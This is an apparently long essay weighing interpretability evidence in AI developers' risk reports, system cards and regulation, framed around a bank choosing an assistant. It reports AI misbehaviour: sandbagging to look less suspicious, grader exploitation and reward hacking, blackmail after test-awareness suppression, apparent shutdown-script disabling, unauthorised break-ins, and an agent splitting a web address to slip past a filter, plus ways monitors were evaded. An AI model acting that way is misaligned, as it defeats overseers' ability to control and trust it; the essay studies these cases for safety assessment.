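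Anthropic's experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can happen when a study is summarized. Across the 14 patterns that Anthropic suppressed, the rate of misaligned actions ranged from 0% to 8–9%. Google DeepMind's summary mentions one pattern and a rate of roughly 8%. The post later adds that several patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it commit blackmail, so researchers had to keep experimenting.

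If suppressing a pattern has a 5% chance of causing some misbehaviour by accident, trying 14 patterns would produce at least one such accident 51% of the time. Anthropic's ten randomly chosen controls caused no misaligned actions, but a 5% accident rate would give that result 60% of the time. Anthropic reported the number of patterns and the full range of results, so readers can check how many of the 14 raised the rate of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind sensibly recommends choosing the pattern that best suppresses test recognition, and never the one that produces the most misbehaviour.

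Selection does less to weaken the evidence from a verified failure. If someone has verified that the assistant lied to a customer, then the assistant can lie, whether the auditors read ten transcripts or ten million to find the case. They still need the total to estimate how often it lies. A reassuring finding can't show that the assistant never lies, because one honest conversation is compatible with any amount of lying elsewhere. When the bank doesn't know how much selection took place, it should therefore discount a reassuring finding more heavily than a verified failure.

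### What researchers have measured

There is little measured evidence of publication bias in interpretability. Measuring it would require a list of the analyses that researchers started, including the ones they dropped, and no such list seems to exist.

There is much better evidence of weak comparisons between methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that relatively few studies had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods. When Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made that comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Autoencoders had also looked promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods then achieved similar results.

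*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, unlike those of a real model. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, so this figure doesn't apply directly to language models. But together with the good label scores that Heap and colleagues obtained from untrained networks, it suggests that the field's usual scores can be high even when the tool has missed most of the true features.

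### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in detail that sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simpler method at recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. The team had invested heavily in autoencoders and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. They released the results as an informal post because they didn't consider the material a good fit for a paper.

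The researchers studied activations at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. They then tested on another 3,850 examples, with requests from other collections and with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

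The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the full activations. The team expected it to do well on familiar data but thought autoencoder features might do better in new conditions. A classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to depend on chance patterns in the training data.

The results were the opposite. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and about 0.999 in the new conditions. The score is the probability of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together fitted it and handled similar examples well, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe in the new conditions. Further training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

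The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. With the original autoencoder, performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 in the new conditions, about 27 times as much. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered until the requests changed. A bank whose customers keep phrasing requests in new ways would have missed most of that loss if it had tested only on familiar examples.

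The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers fixed this before the comparison. They acknowledge that the fix also helped the linear probe, which biased the comparison slightly against autoencoders.

The team lowered the priority of autoencoder research, though it didn't call the tool useless. It did so partly because of this experiment, but also because other groups had reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and most successes came from narrow or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues thought that one failure, like one cherry-picked success, should not change anyone's mind very much.

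Marks disputes what the experiment tested, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a linear probe because the labellers' idea of harm may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Marks also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only as a classifier. On that view, the probe's success shows that interpretability as a whole is less needed than people thought, and isn't evidence against autoencoders in particular. Nanda, who worked on the study, replied that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap in performance counts against autoencoders whatever its cause.

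Nanda's argument is stronger for the bank, because an audit reporting that no harmful-intent feature was active is useful only if the feature matches what the bank means by harm. Marks's argument matters more to someone deciding whether better autoencoders would solve the problem.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, measures progress on a concrete task and tries the simplest methods first. The team thinks it made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt activations from few features, even though nobody could say what a somewhat better score would make possible.

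One of its examples used no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looks like an attempt to resist shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

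Anthropic has made a similar change and favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey described on 3 December 2026. Lindsey emphasises a growing need, whereas Google DeepMind had stressed its disappointment with the older programme. Unwritten reasoning is a concern beyond Claude, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

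This shift will probably affect which findings readers see. Investigations that start from an incident examine a model that has already misbehaved, so if Anthropic does more of them, a larger share of its published findings will be alarming even if its models are no worse than before.

### What this means for earlier demonstrations

Demonstrations that researchers confirmed by intervention, such as the Texas-to-California swap in Claude Haiku 3.5, still hold. But the changes of direction cast doubt on the hope that such results were the first parts of a complete account of how a model works.

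Some demonstrations also turned out to be less impressive than they looked, because the tasks were easier than people had realised. Marks lists three tasks on which autoencoders first seemed to be the best method but a simple alternative later did well. Searching the training data by meaning worked well in Anthropic's auditing game, linear probes could find accidental patterns in datasets, and deleting gendered words worked well for removing gender bias from a classifier. The autoencoders did succeed at all three tasks, but success on an easy task is weak evidence that a tool would find a flaw that other methods miss.

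The teams' decisions are only modest evidence against the older methods, because researchers also switch to other work when a new problem becomes urgent. In June 2026, Anthropic still described sparse autoencoders as valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour.

Those who still pursue full understanding can reply that autoencoders were unnecessary. If Cammarata is right that networks were never tangled, researchers didn't need a second network to untangle them, and the failures of autoencoders are little reason to give up on understanding the original network. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, now suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, which leaves 2–4% not yet understood.

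That would be a remarkable improvement, but Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. Running the same audit on a network with random weights would make the percentages more convincing. Understanding neurons one at a time is also not enough, as the group-operation networks showed.

Others object to the pragmatic approach itself. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by starting from their uses, and gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparison with simple methods creates a selection effect of its own, because the work that survives is whatever beat those methods, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

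These are good reasons to keep funding ambitious research, which Google DeepMind also considers one bet among several. But they don't make existing findings stronger, and the bank has to decide about its assistant with the tools that exist. Google DeepMind adds that concrete tasks can also test understanding. For example, researchers can try to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

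### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for researchers to report how many analyses they tried and how each one came out. If seven of ten independent analyses are reassuring, the combined ratio is 256 and the bank's estimate falls below 0.1%. If only five are, it stays at 10%. But it is hard to decide what counts as one analysis. Smith and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, positions in the text and ways of selecting features, which a strict reader might count as dozens of analyses. They described many of these choices, which is more useful than giving only a total, though readers still have to trust that a list is complete.

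When researchers register a test in advance, readers have to take less on trust. Before seeing any results, the researchers file a dated record of the prompts, the features, the threshold and the result that would count against the model. Exploratory work can't meet this standard. According to Google DeepMind, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment began with somebody wondering what would happen. The company lets exploratory projects choose a confirming task afterward.

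Researchers can explore freely and then register one test on fresh data. Suppose the supplier picks a reassuring result out of ten explorations, and a registered test with a ratio of 4 is also reassuring. The bank's estimate falls to 2.4%, almost entirely because of the registered test. This assumes the new test doesn't share the old one's mistakes, such as a mislabeled feature, which fresh data won't correct.

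Blind audits of planted flaws keep auditors from steering towards an answer they already know. But a developer can still publish only the audits that went well, so readers also need to know how many were run in total.

Outside replication is the most convincing remedy, but it is expensive, and replications aren't always as independent as they look. Smith and colleagues reached conclusions similar to those of Kantamneni and colleagues, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than autoencoders did, and a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage. Few people are available to do this checking. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the subject.

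Developers can make replication easier by releasing their tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published both their training code and the autoencoders in which Lek and colleagues found many false claims. For closed models like the bank's assistant, replication depends on whether the developer gives outsiders access.

The bank can also ask its supplier to commit, before an analysis starts, to publishing the result by a fixed date, whatever it is. If nothing appears by then, the missing report is itself evidence. Suppose the supplier ran one analysis with a ratio of 4 and would withhold only a worrying result. The bank should then raise its estimate of danger from 10% to 31%, just as it would have if the worrying result had been published.

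## How developers cite interpretability when they release models

Most of what a bank can read about a model's internals comes from the company that wants to sell it the model. The findings appear in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests at release, and in risk reports, where the developer argues for an overall level of risk. A reader can weigh a finding by leaving it out and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. If it does, the finding added little support, however prominent it was.

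In 2024, Anthropic sketched a safety case built on interpretability, and in 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Even if a method caught 80% of dangerous models, the bank would still face a 2.2% chance that the model was dangerous after a clean result. The average success rates in *AuditBench* were well below 80%.

### The Mythos Preview risk update

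In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the danger that a model with a lot of access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The model would have to attempt this and the attempt would have to succeed, so Anthropic assesses the two separately:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

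Evidence about alignment affects the first factor, and evidence about monitoring and security affects the second. A clean interpretability result can lower only the first factor, because Anthropic's main monitors check what models write and do, not their activations.

Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of white-box work, which looks inside the model. This remark ends an argument that earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, are very unlikely to have had harmful aims and concealed them for months after release. Anthropic reasons that those models were bad at acting covertly and would probably have given themselves away. It then infers that Mythos Preview is probably free of such aims too, since it came from a similar training process. Anthropic gives this inference less weight than it used to, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases.

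The white-box work therefore helps support a belief about older models, and that belief is one of several reasons for a belief about the new one. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 2% chance of hidden harmful aims. If a search that catches 27% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example with 30% coverage, found nothing, the chance would fall to 1.5%. Anthropic would presumably call either figure "very low", so it could reach the same conclusion without the remark about white-box work.

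Interpretability matters more in Anthropic's discussion of evaluation awareness. The suppression experiments are the company's main evidence that Mythos Preview didn't behave well in audits simply because it recognised them. Without these experiments, the conclusion about ordinary work would still stand, because it rests on monitoring of real use, but there would be much less reason to believe the clean results in extreme situations.

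Anthropic also gives detection rates for its text-based monitors. The monitor used during training reliably flagged about 90% of the reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) it was tested on. Researchers then let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks up to 50 times while it read the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks dropped below the threshold for a severe issue. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the internal-use monitors, and the best strategy evaded them almost every time. Anthropic gives no comparable figures with its remark about white-box work, so readers can't tell how much it should reassure them.

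Part of the monitoring argument depends on an assumption about the model's internals. Anthropic argues that a model that attempted harm would probably do so more than once, which gives the monitors several chances. If a model attacks with probability $p$ at each of $n$ opportunities, independently, then

$$P(\text{exactly one attack}) = np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The chance of exactly one attack is largest when $p = 1/n$, and it approaches 37% as $n$ grows. So even a model that tuned its rate perfectly to attack once would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model never attacks in more than half of those cases. If it attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once. Anthropic adds that Mythos Preview is unlikely to tune its rate so well, which is reasonable. But the calculation also assumes that the model's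 decisions are independent, which is Anthropic's best guess, and interpretability could help to test that.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's next report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model, Model 2, that the company uses only internally. It counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, though understanding it might take interpretability tools that don't exist yet. By this definition, a model can be misaligned even if all of its replies look harmless, but most of the report's evidence is about behaviour.

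Anthropic divides the main risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part,

$$\text{risk} = p \times h \times u$$

where $p$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $h$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The report then makes eight claims, most of which say that one of these quantities is low.

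Anthropic's first claim is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which roughly means that they can't deliberately defeat the company's oversight. Several later claims depend on it. Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, partly because the alignment assessment would have found it. Claim 5 is that harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated, largely because monitors would catch repeated attempts. A model that was good at hiding could defeat both the assessment and the monitors. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if the first one did.

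A shared weakness like this can make two safeguards much less valuable than they look. Suppose the assessment misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and the monitors miss its actions 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. If half of each safeguard's failures happen because the model is good at hiding, they fail together about 5.3% of the time.

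### The evidence that models are bad at hiding

Anthropic's evidence for the first claim comes mainly from tests of whether models can reason without writing it down, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise what they do, and choose good moments to act. The models mostly do badly on these tests. In the April versions, no recent Claude model could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Mythos Preview was also worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at performing an action at a specified low rate, a skill that would help a model misbehave too rarely to be noticed.

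A model with strong covert abilities might do badly on the secret-task tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because scores have changed plausibly from one model generation to the next and the transcripts contain almost no reasoning about failing deliberately. It found one exception in April. In a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately chose a worse one to look less suspicious.

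An experiment in the August report shows how a model can adjust to what it thinks a test is for. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. The trained model cheated significantly less on impossible programming tasks when the prompt presented them as a test for cheating, and it often explained that passing the test meant not cheating. The version without this training hardly changed its behaviour.

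Mowshowitz thinks that evidence from natural language autoencoders provides some reassurance on this point. Leaving out the internal evidence could make a real difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert abilities, and that half of the models with such abilities would conceal them. Suppose also that models that lack the abilities or conceal them always do badly on the tests, and that the rest do badly 10% of the time. A bad performance then lowers the chance of strong covert abilities from 10% to 5.8%. Concealment accounts for about nine tenths of that 5.8%, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce its share.

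Reading activations might expose models that fail on purpose. If the autoencoders exposed half of these models and raised no false alarms, a clean reading would lower the chance to 3.2%. If they exposed only 15%, their best success rate in Anthropic's auditing game without access to the training data, the chance would be 5.0%. The internal evidence addresses the right gap, but nobody will know how much of it the evidence fills until somebody measures the true detection rate on test models trained to fail deliberately.

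### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk ratings changed little for almost a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic later called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models. In August 2026, it raised the rating to "low".

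According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models when it raised its risk rating. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had grown. So the models' behavior on real computer systems led to the higher rating, and the internal evidence wasn't strong enough to keep it at "very low".

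Mowshowitz disputes that the arguments ever supported "very low". The eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in the training data, is "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it must be at least "low" too. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

The risk labels don't have strict numerical definitions, so it's hard to say how much any finding contributed to them. A reader can't tell, for example, whether a finding that halved or doubled the risk would have changed the label. In June, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The August report also reclassified the risk from February as "low".

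### Internal evidence in recent system cards

In recent system cards, interpretability has often made the results look worse. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Researchers then searched English descriptions of the model's activations for similar reasoning. They found signs of reasoning about a grader in about 5% of the episodes they sampled, including some where neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

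Most of that 5% may be harmless, since a model can think about its grader without trying to exploit it. A fairer comparison with the 0.1% is the roughly 0.5% of episodes in which the model seemed to be adapting its work to exploit the grader. Even this comparison is loose. Anthropic warns that the 0.5% depends on how it prompted the analysis and includes cases it considers benign. But the researchers read only a fraction of the tokens in each episode, so they may also have missed some cases of exploitation.

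Without this evidence, Opus 4.8 would look better. A reader would conclude that it rarely thinks about graders and that its written reasoning is a good guide to when it does. Claude Mythos 5.2's audit scores would also be more impressive without the internal evidence that test awareness often affected its choices. In Claude Fable 5.2, peralice found signs of a similar problem through a prompt experiment, without looking inside the model. A developer has little reason to pick out results that make its own tests look weaker, so these findings need less discounting for selective reporting than reassuring ones would.

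Anthropic still rated the alignment risk from Opus 4.8 as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. One critic of the system card argues that the methods do not justify that much confidence, and gives three possible explanations for the difference between the written reasoning and the activations. The activations may reveal real thoughts about exploiting graders, in which case monitoring the written reasoning misses most of them. The activations may only correlate with the subject of grading, in which case the tool meant to catch what that monitoring misses is unreliable. Or the thoughts may be real but harmless, which might not remain true of more capable models.

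Anthropic can cite a test in which Opus 4.8 was unusually bad at following instructions about what to include in its written reasoning or leave out. A model that can't control its written reasoning probably can't use it to deceive. But as the critic replies, the test is reassuring only about deliberate hiding. It doesn't address thoughts that are missing from the written reasoning because the model never needed to write them down. Anthropic accepts that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor this behaviour.

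The critic also objects that Claude models did much of the judging. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and scored how well its successor followed Anthropic's principles, and a version of it conducted some of the audits. Anthropic checked whether the judge scored work more generously when it was labelled as Claude's. That is a good test for favouritism, but two models from the same family could still share a blind spot. The descriptions of activations have this problem too, at least in part, because the network that writes them starts as a copy of the model under study.

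Independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated businesses, partly answer the objection. The institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could distinguish tests from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. This gives some independent support to the critic's worry about evaluation awareness. The critic's objections weaken the card's reassurance, but the critic doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

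### Explanations after incidents

When a model does damage, evidence about its internals can excuse what it did or make it look worse. Courts similarly treat someone who takes the wrong coat by mistake differently from someone who knowingly takes another person's coat.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a sealed simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. According to Forkast, the break-ins happened in six of 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. On this account, Claude attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation.

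A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed its operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The website noze points out in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* that the assessment contradicts the explanation from July.

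Even if researchers had found that a feature for simulated environments was strongly active while Claude was breaking in, that would not have confirmed the July explanation that Claude made an honest mistake. A model engaged in motivated reasoning would also represent the target as simulated, because that conclusion allows it to carry on. If the feature is equally likely to be active under both explanations, finding it active gives no reason to favor either one.

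Researchers could distinguish honest mistakes from motivated reasoning by changing whether a real target helps the model succeed. They could give the model the same clues that a target is real in two versions of a task. In one, the model has to stop if the target is real. In the other, it can succeed only if the target is real. An honestly mistaken model should reach the same conclusion both times, while one engaged in motivated reasoning should be quicker to accept that the target is real when this helps it succeed.

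When a model cheats, the lack of an active deception feature is also little reassurance. Researchers at FAR, an AI safety organisation, have shown that training a model to cheat can change its internal representations so that it no longer represents cheating as deception. A deception probe could then fail to flag the cheating because training had taught the model that cheating was acceptable. That model would be no safer, and arguably less safe, than one that cheated while a deception feature was active.

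The August report contains a case where internal evidence counted against the model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), describes how a Mythos 5 agent had to extract data from a web page although its rules forbade internet access. A filter blocked its first attempt. In its written reasoning, the agent called its second attempt a harmless check of whether the network was working, but it split the web address into several pieces, which got it past the filter. Anthropic reported that it had used a natural language autoencoder to read the agent's activations, and that this confirmed the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

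That reading contradicts the agent's own account and fits Anthropic's broader finding that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. But a careful reader of the transcript would have rejected the innocent explanation anyway, because nobody needs to cut a web address into pieces to test a connection. The reading would have added much more if the agent had made an ordinary request with an ambiguous purpose.

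Even when a model misbehaves because of a sincere mistake, the risk may be little lower. If the bank's assistant reveals a customer's details because it sincerely believes the customer is fictional, the details are still exposed. The bank would want to know how often the assistant makes that mistake and what would prevent it. A sincere mistake might call for giving the model clearer information about where it is running, whereas motivated reasoning calls for changes to training.

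The explanations also imply different things about future incidents. If a badly sealed simulation was the whole problem, sealing it properly should prevent more of them. But in August the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A configuration error can't explain that incident, so the model's behaviour supports Anthropic's later diagnosis even without evidence from inside the model.

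To look for more cases, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others at least as serious. The earlier search had missed the fourth incident, which was discovered because Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR. These searches examined what models wrote and did, and no interpretability method in current use could have covered close to that many transcripts.

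### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model couldn't do severe harm covertly, which is similar to Anthropic's claim about covert abilities. This argument needs good tests of ability but doesn't need to establish the model's goals, so removing interpretability would change little. The argument will get harder to make as models improve. Once a model is able to do the harm, the developer has to argue that it wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop it, and evidence about its internals becomes more useful.

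Google DeepMind's explanation of Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown also used no internal evidence. It was still stronger than many explanations that rely on activations, because it correctly predicted that clear instructions would end the behaviour.

OpenAI's documented decisions also depend mostly on models' outputs and abilities. Axios reported in August that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. Evidence from model internals might have helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, because some of the transcripts were unreliable.

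A developer that cites little interpretability evidence has little of it to overstate, but the lack of such evidence becomes a problem when other evidence gets weaker, as GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has. A developer that depends on written reasoning and has no second source to check that reasoning against will struggle to say how much it is overlooking.

The amount of interpretability in the three companies' documents is a poor basis for ranking their models, because it reflects what each company researches and chooses to disclose as well as how its models behave. An outside body that examines several developers in the same way provides a better comparison. METR took a first step toward this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers'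 control.

### What outside reviewers can check

Outsiders can often check an argument but not the evidence behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say the process changed none of their conclusions.

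Reviewers in this position can judge whether a reported finding supports a claim, but they can't find out whether the researchers examined the right layer, how many readings they discarded or what a second method would have shown. A favourable review of the report would therefore be weak evidence that its interpretability findings are true. METR expects future reviews to have different terms.

Mowshowitz also had only the published document to work with, and assumed it contained the best arguments Anthropic could find. Because those arguments were weaker than expected, Mowshowitz became modestly less confident that the risk was low, but still welcomed the report's openness about mistakes.

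Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models went badly wrong. The company ran about 141,000 tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and discovered the break-ins only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic could answer that its main monitoring system was never meant to cover most tests, as it had said in April. That explains the delay, but it also means the monitoring doesn't cover some of the places where models do dangerous things.

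Journalists tend to drop the qualifications. Transformer's headline *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* makes a general claim about the model, although Anthropic's evidence of awareness varied between incidents. A bank that relied on the headline would be more alarmed than the evidence justifies. It might also be falsely reassured, by assuming that Anthropic can tell when Claude is breaking the rules.

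### Whether internal findings have changed decisions

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that internal features had revealed. So, at least in training, interpretability findings have changed what a developer does, which is a higher standard than only appearing in a report.

The most consequential changes to Mythos Preview's training seem to have come from watching the model's behaviour. After staff saw early versions take reckless actions in pilot use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such actions, including gaining unauthorised access and deleting things to get around an obstacle. Some of these tasks began with the model having already misbehaved, and taught it to admit the problem and avoid making it worse. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved versions that predated some of its most effective training changes.

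There seems to be no clear public case of an interpretability finding delaying or stopping a release. The nearest example is an audit Anthropic ran, with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed, before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview. An alarming result could have held the model back, but the audit found nothing alarming.

Perhaps no interpretability finding has yet been bad enough to delay a release, or perhaps developers don't trust the methods enough to delay one because of them. If a developer would have released the model whatever its interpretability team found, a bank reading a reassuring system card can't infer anything about the findings from the release. A developer could settle which explanation applies by stating, before the tests, which interpretability result would delay the release and by how long.

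## How governments and standards treat interpretability evidence

Governments could make developers commit in advance to delaying a release if interpretability research produces a specified result, but none of the main public texts on AI does this. So far, governments have mostly paid for research on model internals and allowed developers to cite the findings. They have less often required developers to produce findings or relied on findings in their own decisions.

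### Paying for the research

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for investment in interpretability because "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and it puts the defence research agency DARPA in charge of a programme. Developers can't cite the plan as official support for their findings, since it is premised on the methods needing more work.

The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view in *Interpretability*, part of its Alignment Project's research agenda. It warns that current techniques may not work on future models, and that nobody has yet shown that changing a model's internal representations is a reliable way to control it.

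One question on the agenda is whether an advanced model could deceive people without using a universal "lying mechanism". If every lie had to pass through the same mechanism, a good probe for it could in principle catch them all. If not, a probe that finds no deception rules out only the kinds of lying it can detect. Another question is whether researchers can distinguish a model's intention to deceive from its record of someone else's beliefs. A probe that confused the two might flag the bank's assistant whenever it honestly corrected a customer who was wrong about a fee.

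### Allowing the evidence without requiring it

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. It doesn't require evaluators to look inside the model. But if interpretability became a normal part of good evaluation, "state of the art" could cover it without any change in the law.

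Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its example evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and "model organisms" (test models with planted flaws). Developers who follow it should also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Suppressing evaluation awareness could help reduce that risk, so the Code allows for internal evidence, but a developer could also try to meet the requirement with behavioural methods alone.

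The Code's most useful requirement, which applies to every kind of evidence, is that a developer justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". If the justification depends on an interpretability finding, the developer should therefore explain what would overturn that finding.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a model. It largely lets developers choose their methods. They must also report certain incidents, including some in which a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Because this definition covers behaviour, finding that a feature associated with deception was active inside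 a model would not be a reportable incident by itself. That evidence might help show whether a model that disabled a monitor did so deliberately.

The UK has gone less far towards regulation. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *Technical primer* defined monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and "other available evidence". Activations fit easily into that last category. The primer also says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

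Scientists wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 to inform governments, and it has no legal force. The report treats tracking a model's internal states as one imperfect safeguard among several.

### Relying on the evidence

There seems to be no public example of a regulator approving or blocking a model because of an interpretability finding. Oversight still depends mainly on text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a now common arrangement in which one language model reviews another's actions, written reasoning, or both. It also reports from AISI's testing that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

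Industry has the same worry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls written reasoning a powerful new tool for oversight, but warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to use it. If that happens, regulators will have a greater need for evidence from inside models. That need won't make the evidence more accurate, and regulators may be tempted to overrate it because they have lost a better source.

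### A customer's right to an explanation

Some laws give people a right to an explanation, which is different from evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a customer refused a loan on the basis of the system's output can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. US law has long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The chat assistant's replies about fees would not normally count as decisions of this kind.

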